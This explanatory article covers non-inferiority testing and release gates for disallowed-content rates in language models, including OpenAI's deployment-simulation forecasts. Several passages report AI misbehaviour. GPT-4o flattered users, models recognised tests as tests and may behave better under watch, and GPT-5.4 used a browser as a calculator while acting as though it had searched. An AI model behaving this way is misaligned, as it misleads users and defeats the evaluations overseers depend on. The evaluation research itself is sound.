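# Non-inferiority tests on disallowed-content rates in language model releases

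## What is compared when a new configuration is released

A non-inferiority test on disallowed content is a statistical check that a company can run before it replaces one language model with another. It tests whether the new model produces disallowed content at a rate no higher than the old model's rate plus a margin the company set beforehand. The method comes from drug trials, and published examples of its full use on language models seem to be rare. Developers more commonly publish both models' scores side by side in the safety reports (system cards) that accompany a release, sometimes noting whether a difference is statistically significant.

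In September 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than its flagship GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-6.1 Sol after only seven days. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, puts the new model 4 points higher on the firm's index of model quality and 31% lower in cost per task ($0.72 against $1.05). Neither figure measures how often the model writes content that OpenAI's policies forbid, which requires separate tests. Small updates can also undergo these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for an October update to two models already in service, has chapters on hard prompts, images and attempts to trick the models. The company's *Deployment safety* page, which lists such reports, shows another update to Luna later that month.

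### The parts of a configuration

A configuration is everything that determines the response a user receives: the model's weights, the system prompt, the reasoning effort, the numerical precision, the routing and the safety filters. The incumbent is the configuration now in service, and the candidate is the one a developer proposes to replace it with. A candidate may differ from the incumbent in only one of these parts.

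- **Weights** are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Two sets of weights can share a product name. When OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT in August 2026, the July version stayed in service in Codex, its coding tool, and the system card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), tells the two apart only by month.
- **The system prompt** is a standing instruction that the developer places ahead of each conversation. In April 2025 an update made the model GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company first edited the system prompt, late on a Sunday night, to soften the behaviour, and began restoring the older model the next day.
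- **Reasoning effort** is the amount of working-out that a model does before it answers. Paying ChatGPT users can set it with a slider, so one set of weights reaches the public in several configurations.
- **Numerical precision** is the number of digits with which the servers store the weights and calculate with them. Coarser numbers make a model cheaper to run, and the rounding can occasionally tip the choice of the next word.
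- **Routing** decides which model handles a request. At the launch described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model, and smaller versions took over once a user had reached a usage limit. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the mix of answers could shift while every model behind it stayed the same.
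- **Safety filters** are separate classifiers that watch a conversation and can block a response. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, tested variants of one underlying model under different safeguards and saw different refusal behaviour.

The comparison should cover the whole configuration, because parts that look harmless individually can interact. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial individually, but its early assessment was that together they may have made the model flatter users. Testers can also run the wrong configuration by accident. OpenAI corrected the health scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nineteen days after Astra's release because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations.

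### Disallowed content and over-refusal

Disallowed content is whatever a developer's policy forbids its models to produce. The categories vary somewhat by company and year. OpenAI's August card has eight for adult users: violent illicit behaviour, nonviolent illicit behaviour, extremism, hate, self-harm, gore, sexual content, and sexual content involving minors. "Illicit behaviour" covers help with wrongdoing, such as advice on committing a crime. The thresholds are stricter in some areas for users the company believes are under 18, so an answer acceptable for an adult may count as a violation for a teenager.

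The boundaries between categories also change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) merged harassment into hate and renamed the violence category "gore" to distinguish graphic descriptions from requests for help with violent acts. The renaming did not change the test, but merging categories changes what a score covers. A fair comparison therefore requires judging the incumbent and the candidate under the same version of the policy.

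The disallowed-content rate is the share of responses that break the policy on a stated set of prompts. OpenAI long published the opposite measure, not_unsafe, which is the share of responses that a grader (another language model) labels as not breaking the policy. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914 on not_unsafe for sexual content, which means a disallowed-content rate of 8.6%. The prompts were deliberately hard, and ordinary users meet such content far less often. In the Astra card, OpenAI calls not_unsafe the "safe completion rate" and applies it to the model's actions as well as its words.

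Refusing is only one way to keep the disallowed-content rate low. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models to produce what it calls safe completions, in which the model tries to be as helpful as the policy permits. The training focuses on the model's answer more than on the apparent intent of the question. A model that can only comply or refuse badly handles questions that have a harmless general answer but a dangerous detailed one, as can happen in biology or computer security.

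Developers report over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests, alongside violations because a model that declined every request would never break a content policy but would be useless. A lower violation rate alone could mean that a model is better at distinguishing dangerous requests, or only that it refuses more. In a system card, Anthropic places its results on benign requests directly after its results on harmful ones. OpenAI plots the two against each other for Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) claims that more unsafe requests are handled safely and fewer requests are refused needlessly.

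Filters, like models that refuse too readily, can hinder legitimate users. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its new cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It acknowledged that the safeguards could interfere with legitimate use, and gave affected users a button to retry the prompt on a less capable model.

### The order of checks

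OpenAI gave the fullest public description of the sequence after the GPT-4o episode. A finished candidate first goes through offline evaluations, in which the developer runs it on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and scores the answers. Staff who know the intended behaviour well also spend time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". The company also runs safety evaluations, which it describes as blocking, meaning that a candidate that does not meet the required standard is not released. In 2025 these dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might try to cause, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery.

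Fixed prompts give both configurations the same questions, but they reveal little about how often violations occur in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI has added a step it calls deployment simulation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, from users who allow such use of their data. It excluded conversations containing images or other media, sampled evenly from the rest, and had the new model rewrite only the last reply. Automatic labelling then gave a forecast for each category, such as about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns. The method is safe to run before release because no user sees the rewritten replies. However, since no user responds to them either, it misses violations that would have occurred later in the conversation.

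The developer next runs a trial on a small share of users, usually an A/B test, in which some users get the candidate and others get the incumbent over the same period. In its 2025 process, OpenAI looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users in the GPT-4o trial liked the flattering model, and OpenAI released it despite the doubts of some of its expert testers. A trial can measure safety directly if the developer also grades a sample of the responses. In the August 2026 card, the offline and online results disagreed. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments. The company released the model and promised to look into the disparity. The offline test used adversarial simulated users, which may explain part of the gap, but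 a small trial can also contain too few bad responses to show a change.

Full release may take days. OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update over a Thursday and a Friday. It brought GPT-6 Sol and Luna to ChatGPT in phases to keep the service stable, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). Monitoring continues afterwards. OpenAI found the flattery in GPT-4o through monitoring over the weekend, and returning to the old version then took around 24 hours. If a developer relies on monitoring after release to catch a problem, some users will receive the bad responses first.

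### Guardrail metrics and guardrail filters

Engineers use the word "guardrail" for two different things. A guardrail filter is a part of the product that acts on one conversation at a time and can stop a response from reaching the user. OpenAI describes its system-level classifiers, which are filters of this kind, as one layer of protection, alongside the refusals it trains into the model and the detection of abuse after the fact. A guardrail metric is a number that describes a whole configuration, such as its disallowed-content rate. A release can go ahead only if this number doesn't get worse by more than a set amount.

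OpenAI runs its tests on hard prompts with the system-level safeguards switched off, to see how the model behaves by itself. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol showed a significant decline on sexual content in these tests, and OpenAI pointed to an additional safeguard in ChatGPT meant to keep graphic erotic content from users. A developer who sets a limit has to say whether it applies to the model's score without safeguards or to the rate of disallowed content that users receive with the safeguards on.

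### Two configurations and what a sample can show

In an invented example, configuration A, the incumbent, violates the content policy in 50 of every 100,000 ordinary responses, a rate of 0.05%. Configuration B, the candidate, is cheaper to run and scores higher on quality. The developer would like to release B but does not yet know its violation rate. A rate of this size is realistic. In the July simulation, OpenAI put disallowed sexual content at 0.05% for GPT-5.5 and 0.07% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

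Nobody can observe the true rate of a configuration, since that would mean grading everything it will ever write. A developer grades a sample, and the share of violations in it is the sample rate. Chance moves this figure about. If the developer drew 100,000 of A's responses again and again, most draws would contain somewhere between 36 and 64 violations, although A itself had not changed. (This and the following calculations assume that the responses are independent of each other and that the grader makes no mistakes.)

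A confidence interval puts a range around the sample rate to allow for that movement. The procedure for building a 95% interval produces a range that contains the true rate in 95% of cases over many repeated samples. For a sample of 100,000 responses with 50 violations, the interval runs from about 37 to 66 per 100,000. A sample of 10,000 with 5 violations has the same sample rate, but its interval runs from about 16 to 117 per 100,000. The smaller sample is therefore consistent with a rate less than a third of A's true rate or more than twice as high.

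Suppose the developer grades 100,000 responses from each configuration and finds 50 violations for A and 60 for B. B's observed violation rate is a fifth higher. The usual way to judge whether chance could explain the gap starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may contradict. Here the null hypothesis is that A and B have the same true rate. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption holds. It is about 0.39 when gaps in either direction count, so two identical configurations would differ by at least this much in roughly two comparisons out of five. The p-value is commonly misread as the probability that A and B are identical.

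Researchers pick a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and call a result statistically significant if the p-value falls below it. OpenAI used 0.1 for its simulated rates. A fall in a score that misses the threshold is what OpenAI had in mind when it put some of the lower GPT-5 results down to "natural noise". (A non-inferiority test begins from a different null hypothesis, namely that B is worse than A by at least the tolerated amount.)

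Statistical power is the probability that a test will give a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. If B's true rate is 60 violations per 100,000 responses, a fifth higher than A's, a test with 100,000 graded responses from each configuration and a significance threshold of 0.05 has only about 15% power. To reach 80% power, a level researchers often aim for, the developer would have to grade close to 900,000 responses from each.

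## Safety as a limit or as one term in a score

Suppose for now that the developer knows the true disallowed-content rate of every configuration. It still needs a rule for choosing between them. Let q be a configuration's quality, in points on some index, and v its disallowed-content rate, in violations per 100,000 responses.

One possible rule is a hard constraint. The developer sets a ceiling c and maximises q subject to v ≤ c, so it rejects any configuration above the ceiling, however high its quality. Alternatively, the developer can maximise a weighted sum, q − w × v, where w is the number of quality points it would give up to avoid one violation per 100,000 responses. With a weighted sum, enough quality can make up for any number of violations.

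The table below adds quality scores and two more candidates, C and D, to the invented example of configurations A and B.

| Configuration | Quality (q) | Violations per 100,000 (v) | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (incumbent) | 70 | 50 | 65 | 55 |
| B | 74 | 60 | 68 | 56 |
| C | 71 | 45 | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| D | 68 | 20 | 66 | 62 |

With a ceiling of 50, the developer releases C. With a weight of 0.1 it releases B, and with a weight of 0.3 it releases D. If B's quality rose by 20 points, it would release B at the higher weight too, but the ceiling would still exclude B.

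C does not get the highest score at any weight, because B scores higher at every weight below 0.2 and D scores higher at every weight above 0.12. A developer who wants to choose C has to set a limit instead.

### The price that a limit implies

A ceiling on the violation rate implies a trade-off between violations and quality, even if the developer never states one. Suppose the developer can tune how cautious a candidate is, and quality q varies with the violation rate v as q = 60 + 0.4v − 0.002v². Quality peaks at 80 points when v is 100, but a ceiling of 50 limits it to 75. Raising the ceiling from 50 to 51 would add about 0.2 points of quality, and this marginal gain at the ceiling is the Lagrange multiplier. A developer who maximised the weighted sum q − wv with w = 0.2 would also choose v = 50. If the ceiling were 120, the multiplier would be zero, because the developer would choose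 v = 100 even without a ceiling.

So on a smooth curve of this shape, a ceiling and the right weight give the same result, but only until the technology changes. Suppose a new training method doubles the gain in q from each extra violation, so that q = 60 + 0.8v − 0.004v². Under the ceiling, the violation rate stays at 50 and the implied weight doubles to 0.4 points per violation. Under the old weight of 0.2, the rate rises to 75. The developer can fix either the violation rate or the weight, and progress will change the other.

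A short list of finished candidates does not form a curve, and the developer's choices among them may imply inconsistent weights for a violation. A developer who prefers C to B gives up 3 points to avoid 15 violations, so each violation must count for at least 0.2 points. If the same developer prefers C to D, they accept 25 more violations to gain 3 points, so each can count for at most 0.12. A defender of weighted sums would call this incoherent, but a defender of limits could answer that the developer only promised to stay under 50 violations and never claimed that each one below that level counts the same.

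### Fixed ceilings, relative limits and strict priority

A fixed ceiling stays the same whatever configuration is in service, so it can give odd results when the incumbent exceeds it. With a ceiling of 40, neither A nor C is acceptable. If C were the only candidate, the developer could not release it, even though C would give users fewer violations than they get today.

A relative limit avoids this by starting from the incumbent's rate, so v may be at most 50 plus a margin. Non-inferiority tests check limits of this kind. With a margin of 5, C and D pass and B fails. But the limit is lenient when the incumbent's rate is high, and small permitted increases can add up over many releases.

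Strict priority (also called a lexicographic ordering) goes further than either. The developer picks the configuration with the lowest violation rate and considers quality only to break ties. Under this rule the developer would release D, but would replace it with a candidate that had 19 violations and a quality of 30. Exact ties between rates are rare, so quality would rarely affect the choice. People who say that safety "comes first" probably mean a limit, because a limit lets quality matter once a configuration is safe enough.

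### Arguments for a limit and their objections

A weighted sum lets one person's gain offset another person's loss. If a model writes a harassing message, the person harassed gets nothing from the sender's lower price per task. A limit prevents other people's savings from offsetting that harm. This argument doesn't cover every category of disallowed content, since content that encourages self-harm mostly hurts the user, who also benefits from the lower price.

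The objection is that refusals also hurt people who did not agree to the trade. A tight limit on violations gives the developer a reason to make its model refuse more, and who gets refused can be arbitrary. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details on setting off a fireworks material from a distance. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the blunter one, so a professional who phrased the question badly would have got no help. A developer can also limit over-refusal, but sometimes no candidate will meet both limits and the incumbent will stay in service.

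Another argument for limits is that there is no agreement on how many benchmark points equal one piece of extremist propaganda. People who would never agree on that number may still agree to tolerate at most 50 violations per 100,000.

But a hard limit rejects a candidate just over the ceiling however good it is otherwise, which is hard to justify when the harm is tiny. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints in machine learning in *Position*, but they accept part of this objection. They recommend a penalty when the quantity is a soft preference or has no clear threshold, because a hard constraint would then draw a sharper line than the problem warrants. They favor constraints when a requirement is non-negotiable, so a developer first has to decide which parts of its content policy are non-negotiable.

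The last argument concerns launch pressure, which is well documented. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* recalls a Financial Times report that OpenAI employees were worried about the speed of releases and lacked the time to finish tests properly. Ramirez and colleagues point out that lowering a weight relaxes a requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated ceiling is a visible change that others can contest. Ceilings can still move, and according to The Decoder, OpenAI's revised safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise. OpenAI published that condition in advance, so outsiders know more about it than they would about a changed weight.

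A safety limit with no exceptions can block good releases because of sampling noise. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate both have a true rate of 50 violations per 100,000 responses, and the developer grades 100,000 responses from each. If the developer blocks the candidate whenever its sample contains more violations than the incumbent's, it will block the candidate about 48% of the time. Tolerating up to 5 extra violations lowers this to about 29%. Larger samples and a margin chosen beforehand reduce the problem. Letting managers decide after seeing the results also reduces it, but brings back the pressure that the limit was meant to prevent.

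Launch pressure is probably the best of these reasons for treating safety as a limit, because it applies even to a developer that is sure it knows the right weight to give safety in a score. The other two reasons depend more on the category of harm.

### A candidate that halves medical errors

In another invented example, the incumbent makes a medical error in 200 of every million responses and breaks the content policy in 500. The candidate makes 100 medical errors and 501 violations per million, and the extra violation is mild, perhaps a slightly too graphic description of a wound. On a service that gives a billion responses a day, the candidate would make 100,000 fewer medical errors and 1,000 more mild violations daily.

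Under a weighted sum, the developer releases the candidate unless it weights one mild violation more heavily than 100 medical errors. A fixed ceiling of exactly 500, a relative limit with no margin, and strict priority would each force it to keep the incumbent. That is a bad result, and it is what critics mean when they say such rules give tiny harms unlimited weight. A margin of 50 per million or a fixed ceiling of 600 avoids this result.

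The strictest versions could not work as intended. The developer would need to grade nearly 8 billion responses from each configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 500 to 501 per million at the usual 0.05 threshold. With a much smaller sample, whether the candidate passed would depend mostly on chance.

If the additional violation is sexual content involving a minor and the developer weights all violations equally, the weighted sum still approves the candidate, and so does a limit with a margin of 50 on the total rate. Many people would reject both decisions. The problem is counting mild and grave violations equally, which neither rule can fix. A developer can keep a margin for mild content and set a separate, much tighter limit for the gravest categories. This implicitly gives grave violations a very large weight, which seems more defensible.

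### What developers say about their release gates

Developers describe their safety reviews as gates, which are limits in form because a model that doesn't pass does not move on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments; in internal deployment, employees use it for practical work; in external deployment, it becomes available more broadly. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next. The company asks whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and for the access it will have. It may take its conclusions to an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them.

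Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. What counts as sufficient is largely a matter of judgement. An advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice. By August 2026 the company was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes making this documentation a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk like those used in the nuclear and aviation industries, as an aspiration.

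OpenAI's descriptions suggest different roles for safety results on everyday content. In 2025 it called its safety evaluations blocking, which implies a limit. Tom's Guide reported that on its public page of safety scores, which covers harmful content, OpenAI called the same kind of results "one part of our decision-making", which sounds closer to weighing them against other factors. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests that the company repeats across model generations to find regressions. A relative limit requires this kind of comparison with earlier models, though the examples concern misbehaviour such as bypassing restrictions or misleading users.

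Anthropic's recent statements are mostly about training and internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or obliged, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He also proposes a law under which companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, and regulators could block either step. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it requires before it trains its next generation of models. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company will extend its current delay in training if its progress on safety by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic already had a review process before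 internal deployment, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on it.

Google's wording comes closest to a numerical ceiling. Google states in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon that the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) "satisfied required launch thresholds". The blogger thezvi quotes the phrase without much enthusiasm in *Gemini 4 Argon*, and complains that he often could not tell what the scores meant in Google's longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). That report covers safeguards during training and use, and the company's assessment of severe risks. A company can hold itself to a threshold without publishing the number, but outsiders then can't tell whether the threshold changed between releases.

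### Training a model to meet a limit

A gate can only accept or reject the models that training produces, and training usually treats safety as a penalty. The developer minimises a loss f plus a fixed coefficient times a measure of violations g. Ramirez and colleagues prove that this can miss the best model allowed by a limit, whatever the coefficient. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, on condition that sin x is at most some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is where sin x equals ε. The penalty version minimises cos x + c sin x, which is concave over that range, so its minimum is at one of the ends. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For c above 1 it is at 0, which meets the limit with more room than necessary but gives the worst value of cos x. Similarly, no weight could select configuration C in the table.

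They also trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then used a Lagrangian method, which raises the coefficient during training while the model breaks the constraint and lowers it when there is slack. This method hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty coefficient that came nearest the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked. The experiment is also tiny compared with training a language model, so it mainly shows how a coefficient can miss a target and is little evidence of how often this happens in large models.

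Researchers still had practical reasons to choose penalties. *Constrained domain adaptation for Image segmentation* (2019) acknowledges that a penalty does not guarantee the constraint is met, but uses one because training is simpler and takes less computation. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) also uses a penalty, because Lagrangian training can be unstable or fail to converge, and cites several fields where penalties worked well. Ramirez and colleagues ran into this instability on the cosine problem, where the plain Lagrangian method does not converge without extra damping.

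OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies helpfulness and safety scores instead of adding them. Yuan and colleagues give each answer a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and use h × s as the reward. A severe violation has s = 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. An informative refusal can still receive a high reward, because h also counts useful alternatives. The formula matches OpenAI's stated aim of helpfulness within the policy for severe violations, but not for borderline ones. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.6 gets 0.54, which is more than a fully compliant answer with h = 0.5 gets. The reward also does not limit how often the finished model breaks the policy.

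The researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. The model trained on safe completions was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the other model on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. They also found that the method made models more helpful across their experiments. When training improves both safety and helpfulness, the developer has less need to trade one for the other, so it matters less whether safety is a limit or a weighted term in a score.

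A developer can also apply a limit while the model is writing. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each response a safety budget and subtract from it whenever a separate model scores the text so far as unsafe. Once the budget runs out, continuing carries a prohibitive penalty. They prove that a policy that solves the resulting optimization problem is safe with a probability approaching one. In their tests, the safety rate was 100% on one model and 91.04% on another that was less safe to begin with. The theorem assumes a solution that a practical search may not find, and "safe" here means safe according to the scoring model.

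Even a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new prompts, as Ramirez and colleagues warn. Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019, address this problem. The user states a condition and the largest acceptable probability of breaking it. The algorithm picks a candidate using one part of the data, then tests it on held-out data. If the test cannot show with enough confidence that the condition holds, the algorithm returns no solution. When the condition is a limit relative to the incumbent, this test is a non-inferiority test.

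## How the disallowed-content rate is measured

The examples so far treated each configuration's violation rate as known, but a developer has to estimate it, and the estimate depends heavily on the method. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), gives two rates of graphic violence for the same model, GPT-5.4. On OpenAI's hard test prompts, 16.9% of the model's responses broke the policy. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the rate was 13.7 per 100,000. The first rate is about 1,200 times the second, but both can be correct because the prompts are different.

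The rate also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI mostly counts single replies. A developer that counted conversations with at least one violation would report a much higher rate. If 1% of replies break the policy, independently of each other, about 9.6% of ten-reply conversations contain a violation. The mix of requests affects the rate too. If a cheaper model attracts many more harmless coding questions, its violation rate falls even though the number of violations stays the same.

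### Standard sets, challenge sets and simulated users

A standard set is a fixed collection of plainly harmful requests. Current models answer nearly all of these acceptably, so the sets have become saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to tell good models apart. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* marks a well-known set of 400 such requests as saturated. A model that breaks the policy on 0.2% of requests would fail on fewer than one of the 400 on average. A standard set can still reveal a large fault, such as a new system prompt that stops most refusals.

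Two developers could both quote a score on the same standard test set, such as HarmBench, and have measured quite different things. The HarmBench results that Stanford AIMS Lab reports come from a leaderboard that sends each request directly and grades the reply with its own classifier. The original test applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different classifier.

OpenAI moved to challenge sets because its standard sets had saturated. It built them from real conversations in which its existing models had given poor answers. These sets show whether a candidate handles known weak spots better than the incumbent does, but selecting prompts this way can make the candidate look safer than it is relative to the incumbent. If two models each fail on their own random 1% of prompts, and a developer builds its set from the incumbent's failures, the incumbent will fail on nearly all of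 the set and the candidate on about 1%, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI draws on the failures of several models, which should weaken this effect but may not remove it.

A challenge set doesn't measure how often violations happen in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts about nonviolent wrongdoing, but Williams and colleagues found 11.4 violations of that kind per 100,000 replies in ChatGPT.

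Fixed prompts miss problems that build up over a long exchange. To catch these, OpenAI has another language model play the user and respond to the tested model. The company added such tests for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot) before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The grader checks every reply in the conversation instead of only the last. The simulated users are realistic but deliberately adversarial, so the result shows how the model behaves under pressure but doesn't estimate how often real users will apply that pressure.

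Models can also recognise many tests as tests, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will have a higher violation rate in use than in the test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. These tests covered coding, mathematics and scheming, so the figures may not carry over to challenge sets made from real conversations. The problem seems to be growing in at least one developer's models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

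### Deployment simulation step by step

A representative-traffic estimate predicts how often people will receive disallowed content in ordinary use, which the other tests do not measure. OpenAI produces this estimate by deployment simulation, a six-step procedure.

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the incumbent. It keeps each conversation up to and including the drawn message and deletes the rest. A conversation with 50 user messages is therefore 50 times as likely to supply one as a conversation with a single message.
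2. The candidate writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the live product.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the developer adds any it finds to the list.
4. The developer fixes the grader's instructions for each category, and the grader labels the new replies. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, set to high reasoning effort.
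5. The incumbent also regenerates replies to its own past conversations, and the developer compares the two simulated rates.
6. After release, the developer runs the same graders on live conversations to find out how good the forecast was.

Step 5 is useful even though the developer could measure the incumbent's live rate directly, as the harassment figures for GPT-5.4 show. The simulation put GPT-5.4 at 36.5 violations per 100,000 replies, about a third below the live rate of 56.0 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. But the simulation also underestimated GPT-5.2, at 37.6, so comparing the two simulated rates suggested a fall of only 3%. The live rate rose by 13%, to 63.4. Comparing the simulated rates still gave the wrong direction, but the error was much smaller.

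This works when the simulation understates both configurations by a similar factor. If it halves every rate, true rates of 50 and 60 become 25 and 30, and the candidate's rate is still a fifth higher. But the absolute gap shrinks from 10 to 5, so a limit on the absolute increase becomes easier to pass.

The result also applies only to the traffic included in the measurement. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, the coding tool Codex, and the API through which other companies use the models. The result would not reflect a change that made violations more common only among API users.

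Replies that depend on tools are harder to simulate, because the web page or code repository that the incumbent used may have changed, and an unreleased model could do damage by acting on live systems. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. For internal coding sessions, they gave this simulator the original session, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A second model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the added material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

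### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI published early research on this method in December 2025 and included a pilot in the GPT-5.4 card in March 2026. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The live violation rate that the researchers later measured was 36% higher. OpenAI used the pilot mainly to catch large deteriorations, and concluded that "very significant increases" were unlikely. A 36% error barely affects that conclusion, but it would matter a great deal in a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10% or 20%.

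The June paper tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts in advance for 20 categories, nine of which OpenAI also covers with hard prompts. They revised the forecasts in April, after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, because they had made the simulation more realistic. The table gives the nine categories. Rates are in violations per 100,000 replies, except those for hard prompts.

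| Category | GPT-5.4, hard prompts | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, live | GPT-5.2, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 15.9 | 24.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 7.9 | 12.3 | 7.2 |
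| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 13.2 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

The simulated rate was too low in six of the nine categories, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a developer with a fixed ceiling on the rate. Across all the releases, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast is 10, the true figure is typically near 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

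The researchers had also predicted that their method would beat a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The data didn't support this. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). The researchers explain that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes the naive forecast hard to beat, and that the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is a fair defence because large changes matter most, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change.

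The simulation's forecasts were closer to the live rates than the hard-prompt forecasts in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). To turn a hard-prompt score into a forecast, the researchers fitted the relation between earlier models' scores and their live rates. They do not treat the simulation's advantage as confirmed, because they corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

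The direction of change may be the most useful thing to predict for a release decision. Over three successive releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases, and testing on hard prompts did so in 16. In the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 and the hard-prompt test in 7. Three of the hard-prompt test's six misses in those cases were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction.

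The simulation missed only one large change, in sexual content, the most common of these violations. Both the simulation and the hard prompts predicted a fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the live rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. A developer with a limit on that category could have passed both tests comfortably and then exceeded the limit in live use.

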